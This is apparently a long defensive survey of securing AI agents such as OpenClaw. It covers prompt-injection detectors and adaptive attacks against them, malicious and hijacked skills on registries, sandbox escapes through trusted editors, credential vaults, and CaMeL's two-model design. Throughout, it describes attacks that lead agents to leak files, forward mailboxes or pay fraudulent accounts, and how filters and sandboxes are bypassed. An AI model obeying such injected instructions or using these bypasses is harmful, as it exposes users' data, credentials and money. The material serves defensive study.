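|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

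Marking made almost no difference to the adaptive attacker. The four detectors raised the median number of tries the attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is little extra work for an automated search. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but it stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues add that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem.

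Human attackers were more successful than the search. In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, over 500 participants collectively defeated every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, people broke all of them and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded. The best individual to attempt all 29 broke 75%.

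The attackers in these tests had advantages that a criminal would often lack, because few victims' systems reveal a detector's confidence score and hundreds of failed emails might attract attention. But anyone can install OpenClaw, add a publicly available detector, practise in private and send only the email that worked. The attacker's main uncertainty is then whether the victim's request will resemble the ones used for practice.

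The closest thing to a replication on a current system is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reused the 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Its attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 tries, and an open-source attack from 2025 succeeded in 2. In the earlier test, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor had succeeded in roughly 45% of scenarios by the 22nd try. The attackers differ, and 25 tries is not many, but the newer system was probably much harder to break. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filters and how much from the model.

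### What filters and newer models do stop

Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues call detectors a limited but useful component, because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. A detector needs no change to the model it protects. Blocking easy attacks helps when anyone can send an email, since most senders of hostile text will not run an 800-step search. Google uses its classifiers in this limited role, and its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists them alongside training against attacks, removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions.

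Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, give an idea of how much external safeguards help. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card (the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests), all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the eventual breaches, but a persistent attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

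Newer models resist more attacks unaided. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections. Both readings could be right if they rest on different tests, as the gap between coding and graphical interfaces for Opus 4.6 suggests. By September, the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* was describing a further improvement.

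Older attacks have also become much less effective. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two automated attackers, trained by trial and error, found no successful injection against frontier models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the public contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks taken from that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

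Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, share notes and compare their best attempts as they search for a working injection, with 320 tries between them. In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon, with no external filters, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and 66% after 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% after 320 tries, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each.

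The attacker's calls were mostly harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows stray instructions rather than whether it recognises a crime. A model that made the harmless call might well refuse to send out a tax folder, so Gemini 4 Argon's 34% failure rate does not measure how often it would help steal data. However, the researchers note that attackers can assemble a harmful action from steps that each look innocent.

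Gemini 4 Argon's resistance depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When older Flash models ran the search, Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. Its resistance fell to 87% only when a second copy of Argon attacked. A low attack success rate in a system card therefore reflects the attackers available at the time, and may not last once criminals have better models. A cheap open-weight model running OpenClaw already offers almost no resistance to a determined attacker, so a filter can contribute more there, though it faces the same attacker.

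Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, allowed 5% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Such training can also have side effects. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment, Meta SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails claiming authority when the user had asked only for a summary, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary Llama model.

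### False data that contains no instruction

An attacker could also send an invoice email with no hidden line. The email copies a genuine supplier's invoice but replaces the bank account number with the attacker's, and the user has asked the agent to pay it. A detector finds no sign of an injection. Marking the email as data doesn't help, because the account number is data. An extracting filter copies the false number into the account field, and a filter that removes commands finds none to remove. The agent then uses the right tool to make the payment the user requested, but the money goes to the attacker.

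*SPILLWAY* addresses a closely related fraud with a rule that replaces any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new number. This would catch an email announcing new bank details, but would also remove a genuine announcement. As described, the rule would not catch an invoice that prints a different number, because the invoice contains no claim that the account has changed.

Attacks like this don't fit the usual definition of prompt injection well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats injected instructions as one category in a wider class of attacks, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for some other part of its context. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, define an injection by authority rather than by instructions. Under their definition, content is an attack if it tries to influence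 a decision that its source has no right to determine. If the user has said to pay only accounts in the company's supplier register, an invoice has no authority over the account number, and a false number on it is an injection. If the user has named the invoice as the source for the number, the same false number counts as misinformation, and detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with 90 cases in which the user's request names the source to base the decision on. In one case, the order record shows that a customer is due a refund of $899.99, but the customer tries to get $1,074.99. In the message, the customer can state a goal (issue the larger refund), misinterpret a value (the recorded figure leaves out a $175 repair allowance) or assert a false fact (the authorized total is $1,074.99). The table gives success rates averaged over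 five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The last row gives the results for a filter from a system called DRIFT, which uses a language model to find and remove injected passages.

| Filter | Stated goal | Misread value | False fact | All attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
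| Prompt sandwiching | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's removal filter | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |

The removal filter cut attacks that state a goal by 84%, but those that misread a value by only 23% and those that assert a false fact by 35%. In two models examined more closely, it completely removed about four in five of the stated goals and about three in ten of the other two kinds. Rewording the attacks to avoid detection did not change this pattern. The filter did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, whereas PIGuard and Protect AI did in the earlier tests. However, these attacks were not tuned against the filter, so 6.6% is not comparable with the adaptive rates above.

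Whether *CommandSans* has the same weakness is unknown. *PARSE* (2026) notes that *CommandSans* caused no significant loss of utility on five benchmarks, but that nobody appears to have tested it on attacks without instruction-like wording.

### What filtering needs from the other layers

To deal with the false account number, the agent needs a trusted record to check it against, such as the supplier register, and a rule that the register overrides the email. A filter can help by passing on the source of each value. If the register has no entry, someone has to confirm the number with the supplier through a separate channel, since a reply to the email might reach the attacker.

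The NCSC post recommends handling the injections that filters miss with limits that do not depend on a language model. It relays the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then open the tax folder, whatever the email contained.

Filters also produce evidence that other layers can use. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a blocked email may be an early warning of a more effective one. A filter that silently deletes a hidden instruction protects the agent from that email but leaves the owner unaware of the attempt. Passing an alert to the approval prompt and the logs would let the owner treat that sender's next request with more suspicion.

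Skills need a different safeguard. A filter that removed instructions addressed to an AI would delete most of a SKILL.md file, because the file's purpose is to instruct the agent. Instead, the owner must decide whether to trust those instructions before installing the skill.

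## Supply-chain verification: checking what gets installed

An owner deciding whether to install the invoice skill needs to know who published it, whether it is the same content that somebody reviewed, what it does, and whether it is safe for this task with these files. Each question needs its own kind of check, but registries tend to merge the answers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub's automated review combines scanner results with information about a skill's origin to produce a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

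| Question | Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published this? | Account login or digital signature | Someone with access to that account or key published it | Whether that person is honest |
| Is it the content that somebody reviewed? | Hash pinning | The files match the reviewed files | Whether the review was any good, and anything outside the files |
| What does it do? | Scanning, a test run, a capability manifest | Nobody found a sign of harm | Behaviour that the check did not trigger or recognise |
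| Is it safe for this task? | The owner's judgement | Its powers suit the job | How the agent will use those powers later |

### What each check establishes

A publisher signs a package digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the package has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but that person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key. SafeClawArena's high rating for signing depends on users rejecting packages from publishers they have no reason to trust.

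As of June 2026, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it, so it relied on GitHub logins to identify publishers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the registry SkillsDirectory also relies on GitHub accounts. A third registry, Skills.sh, has no publisher login and lists a skill once somebody downloads it with the registry's command-line tool. Knowing who wrote a skill is also not enough to establish that it is safe. An OpenClaw maintainer wrote a skill for controlling Roku devices, but ClawHub's review rated it suspicious because it accepted commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose.

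Hash pinning guards against changes made after review. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. The reviewer records the hash of the approved version, and the installer should reject anything that does not match. However, a pinned skill receives no security fixes until somebody reviews the new version and updates the recorded hash.

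A capability manifest is the author's own list of what a skill needs, such as write access to one folder. A scanner can compare this list with the code, and a sandbox can enforce it. Without such checks the manifest is only a claim, and even honest authors often get it wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 345 false alarms about harmless skills that seemed to do something other than what they declared. In 43% the mismatch was real, for example because the skill asked for needlessly broad permissions, and in another 18% the skill had declared no permissions at all.

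Whether a skill is safe for a task depends on who installs it and what they keep on the machine. One ClawHub skill uses a desktop app's access token to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. ClawHub rated it clean, while NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill works as described but involves sensitive access. Installing it might be reasonable for a student but not for a law firm.

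### Malicious skills on public registries

The ClawHavoc campaign came to light in February 2026, after attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers used the skills' instruction files to tell the agent to fetch and run a supposed prerequisite, which was a program that stole browser credentials, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones (12%), and later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew.

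Koi's 12% is a vendor's figure from the middle of a campaign, and other estimates are far lower. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. When Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157, they found clear intent to harm the user in only 95. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious on 31 May 2026. Registries remove malicious skills they find, so a snapshot undercounts what attackers have published over time.

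### How far scanners agree

Yang and colleagues obtained SkillSpector's results for 84,560 ClawHub skills, and it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. If the lower estimates are roughly right, almost none of those skills are malicious. SkillSpector flags so many partly because it assesses how much damage a skill could do, so a warning may be fair even when the skill's author is honest. But a user who sees warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon learn to ignore them.

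Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, a static scanner applies fixed rules to text and code, and SkillSpector also uses a language model to read the instructions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a registry should not rely on any one of them.

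The low overlap also reflects how often each scanner raises a flag. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static scanner 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static scanner did, the overlap would have been only 13.5% of the skills flagged by either. The actual overlap was 10.4%. VirusTotal and the static scanner are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Of the 9,073 skills flagged by at least one of them, both flagged 586, compared with about 340 expected by chance. This limited overlap supports the view that the two scanners detect different things.

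A language model judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. The model used the scanners' results to reach its verdicts, so the verdicts are not independent evidence of which scanner was right.

Holzbauer and colleagues, who don't sell a scanner, found similar disagreement on Skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

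### How often scanners are wrong

Measuring scanners' errors requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Yang and colleagues assembled 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets, and manually checked the labels of those that came from real registries. They tested four scanners that registries use and two from the community. The table shows some of the results.

| Scanner | Maker | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
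|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | OpenClaw | None | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Community | None | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Cisco | None | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Cisco | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Community | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
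| skill-vetter | Community | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Scanners that use a language model did much better than those that use fixed rules, but a more expensive model did not reliably improve them. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

Even the best scanner in the table would raise mostly false alarms on a real registry, because malicious skills are rare there. If 300 out of 100,000 skills were malicious, about the share that ClawHub's review found, Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would catch 279 of them but also block about 6,280 harmless skills. Only about one blocked skill in 24 would be malicious. The true share could be higher, because the test included some harmless skills that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious, or lower, because it left out honest skills with risky behaviour,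 which a scanner would often block.

Most of the false alarms came from ignoring what a skill is for. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues analysed. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in.

When model-based scanners missed an attack, they had usually found the harmful passage but failed to block the skill. This happened in 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the scanner. AI-Infra-Guard found instructions to bias company valuations, then dropped the finding as a compliance matter. Skill-vetter found a step that downloaded and ran unverified code, recommended removing it, and still allowed the skill. An owner who reads the findings as well as the verdict would therefore avoid some of the attacks that scanners fail to block.

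A scanner can also give different verdicts on an unchanged skill. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On one set of real-world skills, the verdict varied for 64.3% of skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector and 16.3% with Cisco's scanner. A publisher whose skill fails could therefore resubmit it unchanged and might get a different verdict.

Better prompts reduced some of these errors. With GPT-5.4, a revised skill-vetter blocked about 9 of 150 harmless skills in one new sample, down from 66, and also missed fewer attacks. But on a benchmark not used in the earlier analysis, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the revision did not help.

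Checking the project a skill belongs to can also reduce false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and automatically compared each skill with its GitHub repository. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The study gives good reason to think most alerts are false, but the exact figure is unreliable. Attackers write their own repositories and can make them look legitimate. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% being malicious. The study also left out ClawHub's skills, which have no GitHub repository to examine.

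### Running a skill before approving it

All of these scanners read a skill without running it. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, which lets an agent use the skill in a sandbox and records what happens to files and network connections. They compared it with Cisco's scanner on unaltered malicious skills and on versions they had disguised to get past scanners.

| Measure | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner |
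|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks caught, unaltered | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| Real malicious skills caught, unaltered | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Real malicious skills caught, disguised | 84–91% | about 10% |
| Harmless skills flagged, including disguised versions | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Average time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds |

SkillDetonate caught 97% of the benchmark attacks and 87% of the real ones, averaged over unaltered and disguised versions. Its main advantage is that a disguised skill looks different but still has to carry out the theft. The size of that advantage depends on the attacker. Ji and colleagues had tuned one of their disguises to Cisco's scanner, but on benchmark attacks disguised by an independent method, SkillDetonate caught 89.3% and Cisco's scanner caught 84.7%.

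Cisco's scanner did better on unaltered real skills, but a few much-copied examples may have raised its score. The 622 real skills came from a collection of 703, in which Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills.

In most of the attacks SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. Others needed an account or a live server that the sandbox lacked. A clean run therefore shows only that one agent did nothing harmful with the skill on one occasion.

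The running time for sandbox testing across a whole registry looks manageable, although Koc and colleagues consider such testing hard to carry out. At the spring's pace of roughly 850 new listings a day, testing each for 153 seconds would take 36 hours of sandbox time per day. Two sandboxes could keep up, but updates and repeat tests would add to the load. Using both methods makes sense because each caught attacks that the other is likely to miss.

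### Changes between review and use

A review covers a skill as it was at the time of the review. Two cases from 2026 show how the agent can end up following something other than the reviewed version.

The security firm AIR published a test skill that claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following documentation on a linked site. AIR controlled the site, which at first led to the genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that Skills.sh uses, found nothing wrong. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

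AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed these claims, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The weakness exists even if the claims are wrong. The security company Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and Anthropic's documentation warns that external content can change after someone has vetted a skill.

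Neither signing nor pinning would have stopped AIR's skill, because the installed files never changed. A test run before the linked page was switched would have found only the genuine page. A registry could require authors to put any instructions the agent must follow inside the package, where a hash covers them. For skills that need live content, the owner has to treat the linked page as untrusted text each time the agent reads it.

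A similar gap opens when a registry lists skills without storing them. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory fetch skills from GitHub, so someone who takes over an abandoned repository can change what new users receive. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way through seven repositories. Those with download figures on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads. AIR reports many more, with 925 hijacked skills affecting 134,000 agents, but this is again a vendor's own count. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies.

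Pinning is the standard defence against hijacking. *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw, which AIR disclosed in September, in how four coding agents applied it: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version from the plugin's repository but never checked that it had received that version. An attacker who controlled the repository could give other code a name that Git, the version-control program, would select instead. The agent would then install that code and report it as the pinned version.

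A user could have installed a plugin from a trustworthy marketplace after a careful review and still received the attacker's code. The marketplace could not fully fix the flaw because the agent does the final lookup. AIR's claim that millions of agents were affected is an estimate of how many were exposed, not a count of attacks.

To fix the flaw, the installer needs only to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by the time the flaw was disclosed. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of a fix for Copilot on 27 September, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The release notes for the corrected version of Claude Code did not mention the flaw, so an administrator who relied on them would not have known the update was urgent.

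### Approved skills in combination

A set of installed skills can be dangerous even if every skill has passed an accurate review and none has changed since, because skills share the agent's context and one skill's output becomes another's input. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) altered real ClawHub skills to create 213 cases in which each skill seemed harmless but the combination caused harm. In one case, an agent summarising a company's earnings call recommended buying or holding the shares without mentioning that the company had 11 weeks of cash left.

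The combinations succeeded in 89.4% of runs on average, across OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models. The success rate was lowest with Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.5%. In three-skill cases, restoring any one skill to its original version cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%. Most of the harm therefore came from combining the skills, and a reviewer looking for a single harmful skill would not have found one.

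Scanners that examined one skill at a time passed 87% to 94% of the altered skills and 91% to 97% of the originals. Examining a whole set together barely helped, as 82% to 83% of altered sets still passed. Skill-vetter, which caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the test by Yang and colleagues, passed 90.5% of the altered skills. An experimental scanner that checks what the skills would do together lowered the pass rate by more than 30 percentage points for one type of combination, but by less for the others.

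These figures cover attacks that Zhu and colleagues had selected because they worked and skill-vetter had passed their parts, so the odds for a new attempt would be lower. The attacker must also get several skills onto the same agent. This could happen if a user installs a bundle from one publisher, but nobody knows how often this happens.

Registries cannot close this gap by reviewing skills more thoroughly, because they cannot predict which ones an owner will combine. ClawHub's listings form about 2.3 billion possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Only the owner's installation shows the actual set. Even 20 installed skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so removing unused skills may do more good than rescanning the rest.

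### A genuine tool used for a wrong purpose

A theft can also happen through a tool that was verified correctly. A reputable company's email plugin could pass every check, and the hidden line in the invoice email could still lead the agent to use the plugin to send out the tax folder.

A stricter scanner would not help, because email plugins are meant to send data out. SkillSpector flagged possible data exfiltration in 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub rated clean and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious, so the warning hardly separates the two groups. Whether a message is legitimate depends on the file, the recipient and the user's request, none of which exists when the owner installs the plugin.

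## Isolation: limiting what a compromised agent can reach

Filters and scanners are meant to keep hostile text and code away from the agent. Isolation limits the damage when some gets through. The term covers three measures. Process isolation restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Authority isolation restricts what the agent can do with the user's accounts and keys. Data isolation keeps outsiders' text out of the step where the agent decides what to do next. An agent can have any one of these without the others, so a buyer needs to ask which kind a product provides.

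### Confining the process

When a sandboxed agent runs a shell command, the runtime starts the command in a container instead of directly on the user's machine. The operating system then lets the command access only the folders the owner shared with the container. It also blocks any system call (a request to the operating system) outside a permitted set and any network connection to an unlisted address. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder but uses more memory.

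NVIDIA's NemoClaw works this way. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), it combines Linux features that restrict file access, system calls and outgoing connections. In the invoice example, limits like these would prevent the agent from opening the tax folder.

NemoClaw does not separate instructions from data or track where data goes between tools. Isolation also does not protect secrets from code that runs inside the same boundary, and NemoClaw's process separation stopped none of SafeClawArena's malicious plugins.

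### Trusted software that acts on the agent's files

Sandboxes for coding agents usually let the agent write inside the project folder and protect everything outside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways around this boundary in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

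It was a mistake to treat a project folder as passive data, because code editors and version-control tools read settings from it, and some settings name a program to run. Trusting these settings was reasonable when the user or a colleague wrote them. But if an agent writes them after reading a malicious document, the editor may run a program the attacker chose, with the user's full privileges. The editor is then a confused deputy, even though it contains no language model.

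The other findings involved similar misplaced trust. One product let the agent run a command without approval because the command's name suggested that it only read data, although some of its options do more. In three products, the agent could contact a powerful service running outside the sandbox on the user's machine. Another sandbox used a list of what to forbid instead of what to allow, and the list missed some features of the operating system.

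Cursor fixed the three flaws specific to its editor, two of them in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed the command flaw in Codex's command-line tool with version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for the report. Cohen and colleagues list the local-service flaw in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as fixed. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. The attacks require a developer to trust a malicious repository, which the researchers regard as an everyday risk.

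Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this boundary, but the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real. Patching individual flaws does not solve the underlying problem, which is that developers' machines run many programs that trust project files. Cohen and colleagues recommend that sandboxes deny access by default and that a person approve any change to files that the host runs automatically. They also recommend recording which files the agent wrote. An editor could then treat settings the agent wrote as untrusted, much as OpenClaw does not load memory it has recorded as untrusted.

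### Confining authority

An agent that reads email needs a credential for the mailbox. If the runtime gives the agent the access key itself, the agent can reveal it, and a thief could then use it from anywhere until it expires or the owner revokes it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent permission for specific actions instead of the key.

A credential vault keeps the key to a service, such as a mail service, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key to a proxy, which checks the request against its rules, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the proxy but cannot steal the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a proxy for healthcare agents, which also limits the frequency, destination and size of their requests. Before the proxy was introduced,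 an audit had found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

The vault also has to tie each key to one service. Otherwise an attacker could tell the agent to contact the attacker's server, and the proxy would send the key with the request. The design in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore attaches a key only to requests for that key's service. It also gives the sandbox no cloud identity, since an attacker could use one instead of the key that the sandbox doesn't hold.

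Some systems protect credentials less well. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that supplies a secret to a shell command only when the command runs, then masks the secret in the output. This keeps the secret out of the model's context, but a malicious script could still send it over the network, or perhaps print it in an encoded form that the mask misses. OpenClaw hides credentials in its console output, but Niu and colleagues point out that it does not yet hide them in its log files.

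Narrower credentials further reduce the damage a compromised agent can do. A mail credential might allow reading but not sending, and expire after an hour. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reviews time-limited credentials, vaults and delegated access, and finds that most agent systems still handle secrets ad hoc.

### A mailbox leak from a sound sandbox

Suppose the user asks the agent to go through the week's email and reply to any supplier whose invoice lacks a due date. The agent must be able to read and send mail. Its sandbox has no flaws, it can connect only to the mail provider, and its key is in a vault.

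One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the past month's messages to an outside address. The agent has permission to read and send messages, and it does both. The connection goes to the approved mail server and the proxy adds the key to a valid request, so the user's mail leaks even though every barrier has worked as designed.

Removing the permission to send would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer reply to suppliers. Limiting recipients to known suppliers would help, unless the attacker controlled a supplier's account.

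Rules about which tools an agent may use achieve little in such cases. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tested Progent, a system in which a language model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 15.4%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. In the runs examined most closely, Progent blocked 5 of 64 harmful calls by GLM-5 and 3 of 52 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight blocks came from rules about arguments, because the harmful calls used tools that the task required.

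To tell a leak from a legitimate reply, a system has to track where a message's content came from and who may receive it.

### CaMeL on one request

The best-known system that does this is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls. Only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside content.

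Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using an example request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
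2. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. It stores the answer in a variable with tags inherited from the email. The privileged model never receives the answer.
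4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of ordinary code that checks the values and their tags. This policy allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user for approval.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding mail and the quarantined model cannot add one.

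An email that falsely gives the attacker's address as Bob's is more dangerous. The quarantined model may return that address, and the two-model design alone would then send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's policy blocks the reminder because the address came from an untrusted email. But Bob's genuine address would have the same origin and tags, so the policy also blocks the legitimate reminder unless the user has already approved Bob's address.

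### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside content may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new branch, however persuasive it is.

The fixed plan alone defeats many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needs an action that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through planned actions, for example by changing the recipient of a payment, so stopping it depends on the policies.

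A plan with many branches gives attackers more ways to exploit it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other possibilities. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. An attacker can put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, so that the agent's planned step for closing banners takes it to the attacker's website. Policies are also hard to write for these agents because the same click can do different things.

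### What CaMeL assumes

The guarantee holds only if the planner's inputs are trustworthy. These include tool descriptions as well as the user's request, and in an open agent ecosystem strangers write many of those descriptions. If the planner reads a SKILL.md file to learn how to process invoices, the skill's author helps determine the plan. A malicious plugin inside the runtime might also bypass the interpreter. CaMeL would therefore need supply-chain verification in a system like OpenClaw.

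CaMeL also depends on its interpreter tagging data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tagging. When a secret determines whether a step runs, CaMeL tags the variables the step changes only if the step runs, even though skipping it can also reveal the secret. Inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make the text count as trusted. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules have a computer-checked proof, which CaMeL lacks.

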